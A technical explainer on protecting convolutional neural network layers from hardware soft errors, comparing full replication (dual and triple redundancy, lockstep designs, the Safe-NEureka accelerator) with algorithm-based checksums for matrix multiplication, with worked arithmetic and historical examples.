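# Protecting convolutional layers against soft errors: checksums, selective hardening and full replication

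## Soft errors and the arithmetic of a convolutional layer

A soft error is a temporary hardware fault that changes a stored or computed value in a chip without damaging the chip. Convolutional neural networks recognise objects in images and are used, for example, in cars, medical devices and satellites. They often perform billions of multiplications for a single image, and one soft error among these can change the network's answer while the machine otherwise appears to work normally.

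The surest protection is full replication, which means running the whole computation twice and comparing the results, or three times and taking the majority. This at least doubles the work. The two most important alternatives for convolutions need less computation. A checksum tests a result against a sum that the correct result must match. Selective hardening duplicates only the parts of the network where errors are most likely to change its answer. How far either method can replace full replication depends on where soft errors occur and what a convolutional layer computes.

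### What causes a soft error

Cosmic rays produce showers of neutrons and other particles in the atmosphere, some of which reach the ground and pass through chips. Chip materials also contain traces of uranium and thorium, whose alpha particles caused the first widely recognised soft errors, in an Intel memory chip in the late 1970s. According to Infineon's *Accelerated Neutron SER Testing and Calculation of Terrestrial Failure Rates*, a transistor in a memory cell collects the electric charge that the particle has freed, which shifts the cell's voltage, and a second transistor counteracts the shift. If the charge in the pulse exceeds the cell's threshold charge, the stored bit flips.

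Dips in the supply voltage can also cause soft errors. *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2021) lists these brief dips, called voltage droops, as a cause alongside particle strikes. As *DRIFT* (2026) explains for chips that run at low voltage to save energy, a lower voltage slows the signals in the arithmetic circuits, but the clock speed stays the same. The chip then records a result before the circuit has finished computing it.

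A soft error corrupts a value without damaging the hardware. *JESD89-1A*, a test standard from the chip industry standards body JEDEC, covers errors that can be corrected by re-reading or rewriting the data. Permanent faults remain until someone replaces the part. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), they come from defects that factory tests miss, weak structures that fail early in use, and wear. Intermittent faults come and go, often appearing only at certain voltages or clock speeds. In *ML Accelerator Reliability*, Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues (2025) give increased electrical resistance as an example of a cause of intermittent faults, and electromigration, in which current slowly carries metal atoms out of a wire, as a cause of permanent ones.

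Permanent faults are a bigger problem than soft errors in data centres. Meta (2025) put silent faults at about one per thousand devices, far above the rate from cosmic rays. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a ByteDance study of 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs), found that such faults often appear only as the hardware ages. Repeating a calculation clears a soft error but may reproduce an error caused by a permanent fault.

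### Why error-correcting memory leaves the arithmetic open

A soft error can hit main memory, the small, fast memories and registers on the chip, or the circuits that multiply and add. Error-correcting memory (ECC) handles errors in main memory well. When the chip writes a word, it computes a few check bits from that word and stores them alongside it. When it reads the word back, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. The usual codes repair one flipped bit per word and detect some larger errors.

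The memory computes the check bits from whatever word it receives. If an adder produces a wrong sum, the check bits will be valid for that wrong sum, and later reads will not detect the error. Hari, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques*, add that designers could extend such codes to small buffers and single-bit registers, but this would take up chip area and still leave the logic unprotected. For main memory, Zhao, Di and colleagues (2020), in *FT-CNN*, cite an average overhead of 40% in memory energy and 20% in running time on computation-heavy programs for a strong code that covers all data.

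In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) put Google's Trillium processor, a chip for neural networks, in a proton beam while it ran a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The main memory reported an uncorrectable error about once per 44 rad of radiation dose. Wrong results with no reported error occurred once per 14.4 to 20 rad, two to three times as often, and the team traced them mainly to the logic and the on-chip memory. These rates exclude errors that the memory's error-correcting code repaired, which its firmware did not reliably count, so they do not show that logic is hit more often than memory.

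### Three fates of a flipped bit

Suppose a chip adds up the products for one output value in a 32-bit register, and the total is 20,000. The chip then divides by 256, rounds, and keeps an 8-bit number between −128 and 127, in this case 78. If a particle flips the bit worth 8, the total becomes 20,008, which still gives 78. Engineers call such an error masked. If the particle instead flips the bit worth 1,048,576, the division gives 4,174, which the chip cuts down to 127, so the layer outputs 127 instead of 78.

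Later layers may mask even that error, because they combine many values and may give this one little weight. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues simulated such a chip in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (2025) and attributed part of the masking to the same rounding and clipping, and part to the network's redundancy.

The second fate is detection, either because error-correcting memory flags a word it cannot repair or because the program noticeably crashes or hangs. The third is silent data corruption, a wrong result that no mechanism reports. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a small image classifier in a proton beam on ten test images, none of which showed a bird. In one block of 100 classifications, the first 61 were correct and the next 39 all came out as "bird". The answers arrived at the usual pace,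 and the system log, a limited memory test and sampled power readings showed nothing unusual. The errors continued until a scheduled reload of the chip's configuration ended the block. The board's main memory had no error correction, but the experiment could not establish which component had failed.

Papers define silent corruption differently, and the definition considerably changes the reported numbers. Hari and colleagues count any undetected difference in a convolution's output. Mahmoud and colleagues count an error only if it changes the network's top-ranked class, so they treat an incorrect value of 127 as masked if that class stays the same.

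### Counting errors: FIT, fault injection and beam tests

Error rates are measured in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Intel's *Failure Rates* gives the example of a design with 5,000 FIT, which has on average one upset in 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years. Rates add across devices, so a thousand such chips would together have an upset about every eight days. Measured rates for silent corruption alone can be much lower. Zhao and colleagues cite a neutron test in which the object detector YOLO had 38 FIT on one Nvidia processor and 96 on another, both too high for the strictest level of the road-vehicle safety standard.

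Natural errors at such rates are too rare to wait for, so engineers cause them deliberately. In fault injection, they alter a value, let the program finish, and compare its output with that of an undisturbed run. They can do this in software or in a circuit simulation. In *HarDNN*, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020) use software to flip one bit of a randomly chosen value in a layer's output. Jonckers and colleagues simulate the circuit and flip one randomly chosen storage bit in the chip's pipeline at a random clock cycle. Software injection is fast enough for thousands of trials, and both methods let the experimenter follow the error through the computation.

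The weak point in measuring coverage is the assumption about what real errors look like. A flipped high bit does far more damage than a flipped low one, so measured coverage depends on the error pattern the experimenter chooses. *CREATE* (2026) modelled an array of 8-bit multipliers at reduced voltage and found that the high bits fail most often, because carries have the longest way to travel there. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) spent over three million simulator hours injecting permanent faults into a detailed model of a data-centre GPU, and found that the probability of a flip fell toward the high bits. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip corruptions involved a single bit. Results for permanent faults do not carry over directly to particle strikes, but they are a reason not to assume that random single-bit flips represent hardware errors accurately.

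A beam test avoids that choice by exposing a running chip to a beam of particles. JEDEC's *JESD89-3B* sets the standard procedure, which measures the error rate in a neutron or proton beam of known intensity. Dividing the number of errors by the number of particles per square centimetre gives the chip's sensitivity, and multiplying this by the natural particle rate gives the expected error rate in service. For Google's processor, the calculation can use the radiation dose instead. At one silent corruption per 17 rad and an estimated 150 rad per year in a shielded low orbit, a chip would have about nine silent corruptions a year, or roughly one million FIT.

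Beam tests show that an output was wrong but reveal very little about where the error began. Beam time is also scarce. When Hari and colleagues tested GPUs with on-chip error correction switched on, silent corruptions became so infrequent that the results had wide error bars.

### What a convolutional layer computes

A convolutional layer takes as input a stack of $C$ two-dimensional grids of numbers, called input channels. For the first layer, these may be the red, green and blue parts of a photograph. The layer has $K$ filters, which are small blocks of trained weights, each with $C$ channels, height $R$ and width $S$. The chip slides each filter over the input and, at every position, multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products to get one output value. One multiplication together with the addition to the running total is a multiply-and-accumulate operation,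 or MAC. A filter's output values form a grid of height $P$ and width $Q$, called a feature map, and one layer's feature maps are the next layer's input channels. The number of images the chip handles together is the batch size, $N$.

With $X$ for the inputs, $W$ for the weights and $Y$ for the output, the whole operation is

$$Y[n,k,p,q]=\sum_{c=0}^{C-1}\sum_{r=0}^{R-1}\sum_{s=0}^{S-1}X[n,c,Up+r,Uq+s]\cdot W[k,c,r,s]$$

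Here $n$ indexes the image, $k$ the filter, and $p$ and $q$ the position in the feature map. The stride $U$ is the number of cells the filter moves at each step. Each output value needs $C \times R \times S$ MACs and there are $N \times K \times P \times Q$ output values, so the layer needs $N \times K \times P \times Q \times C \times R \times S$ MACs.

The formula only sums products of one input and one weight, so it is linear in the inputs. If $X = X_1 + X_2$, every product splits as $(x_1 + x_2)w = x_1w + x_2w$, and the output is the output for $X_1$ plus the output for $X_2$. The formula is also linear in the filters, by the same argument, which Zhao and colleagues write out in full. For example, given an input of 2, one-weight filters of 3 and 5 produce 6 and 10, and a filter of 3 + 5 = 8 produces their sum, 16. Convolution checksums rely on this linearity, which holds exactly for integers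 and up to rounding for floating-point numbers.

Most of the steps after the convolution are not linear. Many deployed networks are quantized, meaning they store and compute values in a short format, usually 8-bit integers. In the GPU software that Hari and colleagues worked with, the chip adds the products in a 32-bit integer, multiplies the total by a scaling factor, adds a bias (a trained constant), applies an activation function, and cuts the result back to 8 bits. The accelerator of Jonckers and colleagues instead adds the bias before rescaling, which it does with a bit shift. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied separately to −3 and 5, it gives 0 and 5, which sum to 5, but applied to their sum it gives 2. A checksum on the convolution therefore has to be verified before these steps.

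Activations make up little of a convolutional network's computation. Hari and colleagues wrote in 2020 that convolutions account for over 90% of it, and they counted activations as 0.6% of the operations in ResNet-18 and 1.1% in ResNet-50, two widely used image classifiers. In 2021, Mahmoud and colleagues put the share of convolutional layers at typically 90% to 97%.

### A layer for the cost examples

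Every overhead calculation uses the same example layer. It has 64 input channels, 128 filters of 3×3, a 56×56 output and a batch size of 1. With a stride of 1 and a border of zeros one cell wide, the input grids are also 56×56. The layer needs 64 × 9 × 128 × 3,136 = 231,211,008 MACs.

| Quantity | Calculation | Count |
|---|---|---|
| MACs for one output value | 64 × 3 × 3 | 576 |
| MACs for one feature map | 576 × 56 × 56 | 1,806,336 |
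| MACs for the layer | 1,806,336 × 128 | 231,211,008 |
| Weights | 576 × 128 | 73,728 |
| Output values | 56 × 56 × 128 | 401,408 |

With 8-bit inputs and weights, each product fits in 16 bits and a sum of 576 products fits in 26 bits, so a 32-bit register can hold every total without overflow. Each weight is used in 3,136 MACs, one for every position in its feature map. A bit flip in a stored weight can therefore disturb the whole feature map, while a fault in a single MAC affects only one output value.

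## Full replication: what it catches and what it costs

Full replication with two copies, called dual redundancy, needs a comparator, a circuit or short program that checks whether the two results are identical. A mismatch shows that one copy is wrong but not which one, so the system has to stop or repeat the work. Triple redundancy adds a third copy and a voter, which passes on the value that at least two copies produced, so the computation continues without a pause.

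Replication works for any computation whose fault-free copies produce identical bits. It covers the activation functions, rounding and clipping that a convolution checksum misses, so some designs check the convolution with a checksum and duplicate only those small steps.

### Where the idea came from

John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, treated error as a normal part of how a machine works. He modelled components as idealised switches, which could represent relays or nerve cells, each with a fixed probability of giving a wrong output. He gave the same input to several identical machines and took the majority result. He proved that this can limit errors, but his construction roughly tripled the number of components for every step added to the longest chain of operations, and he called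 it impractical.

Spacecraft designers mainly worried about parts burning out in flight, where nobody could replace them. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, proposed dividing a computer into modules, building three of each and taking a majority vote of their outputs. The machine survives several failures as long as no two occur in the same group of three.

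The guidance computer of the Saturn V rocket used this scheme for its logic, which was divided into seven modules, and kept two copies of its memory. *Design Methods for Fault-Tolerant Navigation Computers* (Avižienis, 1969) reports that, in simulations, the logic had a 0.9992 probability of surviving a 250-hour mission, compared with 0.973 without the extra copies. The design required about three and a half times as many components, according to *Redundancy*, a NASA guide for designers of spaceborne computers.

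The Space Shuttle replicated whole computers. *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) describes four standard machines that received the same sensor data and ran the same flight-critical programs. The final vote took place mechanically in the actuators that moved the control surfaces. Each computer drove one of an actuator's four hydraulic channels, and the actuator bypassed a channel that kept pushing against the others. The computers also checked one another by exchanging the sum of their commands in each cycle, because comparing every word would have taken too much computing time and traffic.

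Banks and telephone companies could send a technician to a stopped machine, but they could not accept wrong records. *NonStop Advanced Architecture*, by Bernick, Bruckert and colleagues, describes Hewlett-Packard machines for cash dispensers, card authorisation and emergency calls. Each processor had to deliver the right result or stop at once, and another processor then took over its work. For sixteen years these machines ran in lockstep, meaning that two microprocessors on the same clock performed the same operations while a comparator checked their outputs after each one. The goal was less than one undetected corruption per billion hours for each processor, at least a hundred times better than the company expected from an unchecked chip. Slegel and Averill (1999) describe IBM's S/390 G5 mainframe processor, which has two copies of the units that decode and execute instructions on a single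 chip. The copies work in parallel, and a recovery unit cross-checks their results before saving them.

Tight lockstep later became hard to maintain. As Bernick and colleagues explain, newer chips vary their clock speed to save power, and smaller transistors have more soft errors. One chip may stop to repair an error while the other keeps running. Two working chips then get out of step, and the comparator raises a false alarm. The newer NonStop design lets each copy run at its own pace and compares only the data that leave the processor for a disk or the network.

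### The arithmetic of a two-out-of-three vote

Let $R$ be the probability that one copy gives the right result. Assume that copies fail independently and that the voter never fails. The vote is right if all three copies are right, which has probability $R^3$, or if exactly one is wrong. There are three ways to choose the wrong copy, each with probability $R^2(1-R)$, so

$$R_{\text{vote}} = R^3 + 3R^2(1-R) = 3R^2 - 2R^3$$

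With $R = 0.99$ this gives 0.970299 + 0.029403 = 0.999702, so a single copy fails once in 100 runs and the vote about once in 3,400. If each copy fails with probability $p = 1 - R$, the vote fails with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. For small $p$, reducing $p$ by a factor of ten therefore reduces the vote's failure probability by a factor of about a hundred.

Triplication does harm when $R$ is below one half, because subtracting $R$ from the same formula gives $R(1-R)(2R-1)$, which is then negative. With $R = 0.4$, the vote is right only 35.2% of the time.

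If parts fail at a constant rate, after a time $T$ on average, a single part's reliability after time $t$ is $e^{-t/T}$. This drops below one half at about $0.69T$, and from then on a triplicated system is less reliable than a single part. The first of the three parts fails after $T/3$ on average, and one of the remaining two fails after another $T/2$. The system fails at that second failure, so it lasts $5T/6$ on average, less than a single part. Triplication makes an early failure very unlikely but shortens the average life, so it suits a rocket with a 250-hour mission much better than a probe that has to work for years.

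A copy that is already broken at launch also makes the vote less reliable than a single unit, because both remaining copies then have to work, with probability $R^2$ rather than $R$. For this reason, the Saturn computer had detectors that reported any disagreement to the ground before launch. NASA also describes a remedy, which is to switch off one of the two healthy copies along with the failed one, leaving a single unit.

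Soft errors are a much easier case because the hardware is healthy again for the next run. Only the chance of an error during a single run matters, and it is tiny. At roughly one million FIT, Google's processor in low orbit would have one silent corruption per 1,000 hours. If an image takes 10 milliseconds, that is one image in 360 million, and by the formula a three-way vote would fail on one image in 43 quadrillion. Real machines fail far more often than that because their copies are not fully independent and their voters can also fail.

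### Copies in space and copies in time

Replication in space runs each copy of the computation on separate circuits, while replication in time repeats it on the same circuits. Either will catch a soft error in the arithmetic, since a particle is very unlikely to cause the same flip twice.

Repeating a computation on the same circuit and running it on a separate copy differ in how well they catch permanent faults. Suppose one output bit of a multiplier is stuck at 1. If the repeated job sends the same numbers through that multiplier, it gets the same wrong product, and the comparator detects no difference. A separate copy of the circuit would almost certainly produce a different result. This matters most in data centres, where permanent faults are the bigger problem. Running the repeat on a different chip solves the problem but requires a second chip.

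If two copies disagree because of a soft error, repeating the computation (time replication) will usually show which result is correct. Dual redundancy with a retry therefore corrects soft errors with little more than twice the work. A permanent third copy is justified when there is no time to repeat the computation or when the system must keep running with a broken part.

The Shuttle's designers had to plan for both. With three or four computers running, a comparison identified the faulty one, but the last two had to rely partly on testing themselves. Sklaroff calculated that if these tests picked out the faulty computer only half the time, two computers were no safer than one. Soft errors made it important to restore a computer after a temporary failure. If such failures were twice as common as permanent ones, the whole set would be lost 16 times as often without restoration as with continual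 restoration. The crew restored computers during the quiet parts of the flight.

### When the copies agree on a wrong answer

A common-cause failure is a single event that affects several copies at once. Two copies of a convolution often read their weights from the same on-chip buffer. If a bit flips there after the last error-correction check, both copies compute the same wrong feature map, and comparing them doesn't detect the error. A dip in the supply voltage can affect two neighbouring circuits in the same clock cycle. Copies that run the same program also share its bugs, which voting won't detect.

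The danger of redundant parts failing together was already clear in the 1960s. The Orbiting Astronomical Observatory, a satellite project that began in 1960, replaced single electronic components with groups of two or four. Avižienis saw little future in that method, partly because integrated circuits placed components so close together that designers could no longer assume they would fail separately. Triple redundancy avoids that problem if its three channels are far enough apart, but for long missions to the outer planets he favoured a computer that replaces a faulty unit with an unpowered spare.

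The comparator or voter is the other weak point, since its own error can spoil a correct result. von Neumann included this in his formula. If the voter errs with probability $\varepsilon$ and each copy with probability $p$, the output is wrong with probability

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3p^2 - 2p^3)$$

With $p = 0.01$ and a voter that errs once in 1,000 votes, the probability of a wrong output is about 0.0013. The voter accounts for more than three quarters of that, so more reliable copies would hardly help. If the voter's error rate $\varepsilon$ is one sixth or more, repeated voting drives the probability of a wrong output towards one half.

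Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated the voters as well, so that a broken voter spoils the input of only one of the next three modules. Their example was a computer with a 37% chance of completing its mission unprotected, and voters with a reliability of 0.999. Splitting the computer into 67 triplicated modules raised the chance of success to 95% and required 3.2 times the equipment. The best possible split, into 1,000 modules, raised it to 98.8% but required six times the equipment, because the voters then needed as much circuitry as the modules themselves.

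A system with three copies must still combine their signals into one. The Shuttle did this in its hydraulics, and the NonStop machines used a voter with internal checks that shut it down if it failed.

### What a second copy costs

For the example layer, a second copy adds 231,211,008 MACs, and a third brings the added total to 462,422,016. Comparing two sets of outputs takes 401,408 comparisons, less than 0.2% of the number of MACs in one copy. Almost all of the added work is therefore in the copies, so a better comparator would save little.

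On a fixed chip, this leaves at most half the throughput. A processor that can analyse no more than 30 camera images a second would manage 15, unless the manufacturer adds a second processor with its own power supply and cooling. A second processor keeps the delay for each image the same, while repeating the job on one processor doubles it. Hari and colleagues consider this overhead prohibitive for systems with limited resources.

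Some builders use full replication despite its overhead, because safety rules leave them little choice. The strictest level of the road-vehicle standard requires a design to withstand at least 99% of faults and allows no more than 10 FIT of remaining failures. The next two levels require 97% and 90%, and both allow 100 FIT. In 2021 Mahmoud and colleagues, who wanted to duplicate only some filters, wrote that dual and triple redundancy were still common in practice, and gave Tesla's driving chip as an example of full redundancy. In business computing, Stratus sells servers that run two processor-and-memory units in lockstep and continue on one if the other fails.

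### Accelerators that replicate only when it matters

A satellite may need every calculation checked while it avoids a collision, then need full speed to sort pictures of clouds. A chip with two permanent copies would waste half its arithmetic while sorting the pictures. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) presents a convolution accelerator that switches between a fast mode and a redundant mode. Its 16 processing elements form two halves of eight. In the fast mode, each half works on a different part of the image. In the redundant mode, both halves compute the same part, and a checker compares the results before they go to memory.

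Three copies of the controller run in both modes, with a vote between them, and error-correcting codes always protect the path to memory. The controller is small but important. When the team injected 100,000 faults into an unprotected controller, most of those with a visible effect produced wrong results, for example by corrupting a counter so that a loop ended too early, and fewer caused hangs. Duplicating only the multipliers would have missed these wrong results, because the same controller drives both halves.

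The protected accelerator takes up 0.271 square millimetres in a 12-nanometre process, 15% more than the original design. Most of the arithmetic was there already, so the second copy needs very little new silicon and its cost appears as lost speed. The team simulated a 3×3 convolution with 256 input channels, 32 filters and an 8×8 output:

| | Unprotected original | Fast mode | Redundant mode |
|---|---|---|---|
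| Time (microseconds) | 20.4 | 21.4 | 38.9 |
| Power (milliwatts) | 218.5 | 234.7 | 241.7 |
| Energy (microjoules) | 4.45 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| Billion operations per second per watt | 2,121 | 1,879 | 1,002 |

Redundant mode cuts throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%. Supporting both modes lowers throughput by 5% and energy efficiency by 11% even in fast mode. Redundant mode slightly less than doubles the running time because only the multiplication phase takes exactly twice as many cycles, while loading the inputs takes 41% longer than on the original design. ResNet-8, a small image classifier, took 0.94 milliseconds in fast mode and 1.83 milliseconds in redundant mode.

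For comparison, Tedeschi and colleagues cite a design by Syed and colleagues with three accelerators on a reprogrammable chip. When all three worked on the same task, the time per task rose from 5.2 to 15.7 microseconds and the energy from 9.8 to 29.9 microjoules, both about threefold.

After a mismatch, Safe-NEureka recomputes only the small block of output it was working on. For a 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels, like the example layer, this takes 630 clock cycles, or 1.3 microseconds, whatever the image size. Restarting the whole job would take far longer, but at natural error rates either delay would be too rare to affect average speed. The short, fixed delay is therefore useful mainly when a result is due by a deadline.

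The team simulated the circuit at the level of individual logic gates and injected one fault per run, with 100,000 runs for each case. In the original accelerator, between 6.5% and 7.6% of the faults produced a wrong result, and most of the others had no effect. In redundant mode, between 0.20% and 0.25% produced a wrong result, about 96% fewer, and the retry corrected every error that the checker detected. Because each run contained a single fault at a single point, the experiment did not test the design's defence against common-cause failures. That defence runs the second half one clock cycle behind the first, so that a disturbance hits the two at different steps.

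Fewer than 1% of the remaining failures were hangs, which a timer could catch. The others came from faults in the voters and the error-correction logic.

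## Checksums for matrix multiplication and the machines they were made for

A checksum avoids the second copy that gives full replication its high overhead. It compares a sum over the finished results with the same sum calculated from the inputs in fewer operations. Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, turned this into a systematic method for matrix arithmetic and named it algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT). People had long used row and column sums to check calculations by hand, and Huang and Abraham used them to find and correct errors made by a faulty processor.

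### Arrays of cheap processors

By the early 1980s, chips had become cheap enough to build a computer from many identical processors. Huang and Abraham, who worked at the University of Illinois with US Navy funding, were thinking of signal processing, weather prediction and engineering simulations, where matrix operations often take up most of the computing time. They expected circuits to suffer more temporary errors as they shrank, and testing a machine between jobs does not find such errors. Among the known ways to catch errors during a job, repeating every operation with shifted inputs doubled the time, and one self-checking processor design needed 73% more hardware just to detect single-bit errors.

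Their main example was a mesh, a square grid of processors that multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices. Each processor calculates one number of the result. At every step, each row of processors receives one number from the first matrix, and each column receives one number from the second. Each processor multiplies the two numbers it receives and adds the product to its running total, so the result is ready after $n$ steps. They also covered systolic arrays, in which numbers move from processor to processor in time with the clock.

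They assumed that at most one processor is faulty at a time and that it could produce any wrong values, permanently or temporarily. This was broader than the usual assumption of a single wire stuck at 0 or 1. They relied on error-correcting codes and retries to protect memory and connections, so their method covers the arithmetic, which those codes do not protect.

### Row and column sums

Let $A$ and $B$ be two matrices and $C$ their product. The number in row $i$ and column $k$ of $C$ comes from row $i$ of $A$ and column $k$ of $B$:

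$$c_{ik}=\sum_j a_{ij}\,b_{jk}$$

Adding up column $k$ of $C$ and changing the order of the additions gives

$$\sum_i c_{ik}=\sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}\,b_{jk}=\sum_j\Big(\sum_i a_{ij}\Big)b_{jk}$$

The bracket contains the sum of column $j$ of $A$. Multiplying the column sums of $A$ by $B$ therefore gives the column sums of $C$, without using any number in $C$. The same steps for a row give

$$\sum_k c_{ik}=\sum_j a_{ij}\Big(\sum_k b_{jk}\Big)$$

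so multiplying $A$ by the row sums of $B$ gives the row sums of $C$.

In practice, the program adds a row of column sums to the bottom of $A$ and a column of row sums to the right of $B$, and then multiplies the enlarged matrices as usual. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\\4&6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6&11\\7&8&15\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22&41\\43&50&93\\62&72&134\end{pmatrix}$$

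The product of the original matrices is in the upper left corner. The bottom row contains its column sums, 62 and 72, and the right-hand column its row sums, 41 and 93. The machine calculated 62 as 4 × 5 + 6 × 7, which matches the sum of the product's first column, 19 + 43. The bottom-right value, 134, is the sum of all four entries of the product.

Huang and Abraham proved that the checksums also remain valid when a program adds two matrices, multiplies a matrix by a single number, swaps its rows and columns, or factors it into two triangular matrices. This factoring, called LU decomposition, is the main step in solving large systems of equations.

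### Finding and correcting a wrong number

Suppose an error flips the bit worth 8 in 50, which becomes 58. The second row now adds up to 43 + 58 = 101 instead of 93, and the second column to 22 + 58 = 80 instead of 72. The first row and the first column still match. The wrong number must be where the failed row and column cross, and both sums are too high by 8, so the program subtracts 8 and gets 50 again. If a sum itself is wrong, say 90 instead of 93, the second row fails and so does the column of row sums, because 41 + 90 is not 134. The program then replaces the sum and leaves the results alone.

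Two errors can defeat the correction. If 19 becomes 24 and 50 becomes 55, both rows and both columns are too high by 5. The program can tell that something is wrong, but exactly the same four sums would fail by the same amounts if 22 had become 27 and 43 had become 48. If it guesses the second explanation and subtracts 5 from the 22 and the 43, it ends up with

$$\begin{pmatrix}24&17\\38&55\end{pmatrix}$$

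All four numbers are now wrong, yet the rows still add up to 41 and 93 and the columns to 62 and 72, so the error goes undetected. Huang and Abraham proved that the checksums always detect errors in up to three numbers, counting any wrong checksums.

When each processor in the mesh calculates one number of the result, a faulty processor spoils only that number, which the checksums can repair. If the matrices are too large for the mesh, each processor has to calculate several numbers. Huang and Abraham therefore shifted the blocks of the matrices from one pass to the next, so that a faulty processor's errors fall in different rows. They also had each row of the result added up by a different row of processors from the one that calculated it, because a faulty processor could otherwise hide its own error.

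They proved that a processor that calculates $2n$ or more elements of an $n \times n$ result, including the checksums, can always produce errors that cancel out. Guaranteed detection therefore takes at least $n^2/(2n-1)$ processors, slightly more than $n/2$. Detection is not guaranteed on a single processor, but they estimated that at least 99.9% of errors would be detected for $n = 9$ if the errors are random.

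In a common design for modern neural network chips, each unit of a systolic array holds one weight, multiplies each passing input by it and adds the product to a running total that moves down the column. A broken unit affects many results. In *Efficient Error Detection for Matrix Multiplication with Systolic Arrays on FPGAs*, Libano, Rech and Brunhaver (2021) built a 4×4 array of this kind on a reprogrammable chip and injected over 618,000 faults into its configuration memory. Of the corrupted products, 27% had a single wrong number and 70% had several wrong numbers in one row or column. These faults stay until the chip reloads its configuration, so they do more damage than a particle that disturbs one multiplication. The paper also cites GPU experiments, though, in which 49% of the errors affected a row or column.

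The sums are enough to repair a row with several errors if all other rows are correct, because each column sum then covers only one wrong number. Libano and colleagues describe a later version of the method that repairs more error patterns in this way but needs additional steps. They considered correction too much overhead for an error that reloading and recalculating would fix anyway.

### Why large square matrices are cheap to check

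Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ MACs. The enlarged product has $(n+1)^2$ entries, each taking $n$ MACs, so the checksums add $n(n+1)^2 - n^3 = 2n^2 + n$ MACs, an overhead of $2/n + 1/n^2$.

| $n$ | MACs for the product | Extra MACs | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 125% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 20,100 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 2,001,000 | 0.2% |

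For the 2×2 example, calculating the product twice would take less work than using checksums. The checksum overhead falls as the matrices grow, because the work for the product grows with $n^3$ and the work for the sums only with $n^2$.

The program also has to add up the inputs beforehand and the results afterwards. Libano and colleagues count $6n^2 + 3n$ extra additions and $2n^2 + n$ extra multiplications in total. For $n = 100$ this is about 6% more additions and 2% more multiplications than the product alone needs.

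Huang and Abraham calculated the overhead in processors and time. An $n \times n$ mesh needs $2n + 1$ additional processors, so a mesh of 10,000 needs 201 more, compared with 20,000 more for triple redundancy. Adding up a row takes about $\log_2 n$ steps if the processors work in pairs. If an addition takes half as long as a multiplication, checking both rows and columns adds about 7% to the time for $n = 100$.

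Most of this additional computation is unnecessary if errors only need to be detected. Libano and colleagues keep only the corner value, 134 in the example, and compare it with the sum of all results. This takes $n$ additional MACs instead of $2n^2 + n$. When they repeated their fault experiment with this check, it detected 97.4% of the errors.

### Supercomputers: crashed processors and silent errors

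In supercomputing, ABFT was first used against a different kind of failure, the crash of a processor. A calculation running on hundreds of processors normally stops if one of them crashes. The usual protection was a checkpoint, a copy of the program's state on disk from which it could restart. Writing these copies takes a long time, and machines with more processors crash more often.

Bosilca, Delmas and colleagues (2008), in *Algorithmic Based Fault Tolerance Applied to High Performance Computing*, kept the sums on additional processors instead. A crash is easier to repair than a silent error because it is clear which numbers are missing. If the processor that holds the 50 in the example crashes, the others can recover that number as 93 − 43. This takes only one sum, whereas finding a wrong number takes a row sum and a column sum.

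However, the sums have to be valid at the moment of the crash, not only at the end. The team therefore built up the product in layers. The first column of $A$ times the first row of $B$ gives a complete matrix with rows (5, 6) and (15, 18). Its column sums, 20 and 24, equal 5 and 6 multiplied by 4, the sum of $A$'s first column. The second layer adds the rows (14, 16) and (28, 32), and the sums match again.

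Of the 484 processors, 441 did the multiplication and 43 held checksums. The program lost one process and still returned the correct product, with less than 12% overhead over the fastest unprotected version. In another test, a second program killed processes at random times, and the calculation recovered from tens of crashes.

*Algorithm-based fault tolerance for dense matrix factorizations* (Du, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2012) extends the protection against crashes to LU, Cholesky and QR decomposition. *An overview of fault-tolerant techniques for HPC* (Hérault and Robert, 2013) explains why this is harder than protecting a matrix product. The software scatters blocks of the matrix over all processors, so one crash leaves gaps throughout the matrix. Each step updates only the unfinished part of the matrix. The sums for that part remain valid if the program updates them in the same way,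 but it has to recalculate the sums for the finished part. It can also store each sum twice, in case a crash destroys both the data and their sum. Du and colleagues measured negligible overhead on the Kraken supercomputer. *Algorithm-based fault tolerance for dense matrix factorizations, multiple failures and accuracy* (Bouteiller, Hérault and colleagues, 2015) deals with several failures.

Checkpoints are little help against soft errors. Du, Luszczek and Dongarra (2011) pointed out that such an error spreads undetected, so a later checkpoint may already contain it. They used checksums to protect a solver for large systems of equations.

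Iterative solvers improve an estimate round by round, usually by multiplying the same matrix by a new vector. They are especially exposed to silent errors because an error in one round carries over to the next. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (Fasi, Langou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier scheme that tests the calculation every few rounds, saves a copy less often and returns to the last copy after a failed test. The paper combines such copies with ABFT. *New-Sum* covers errors in both logic and memory for iterative methods in general.

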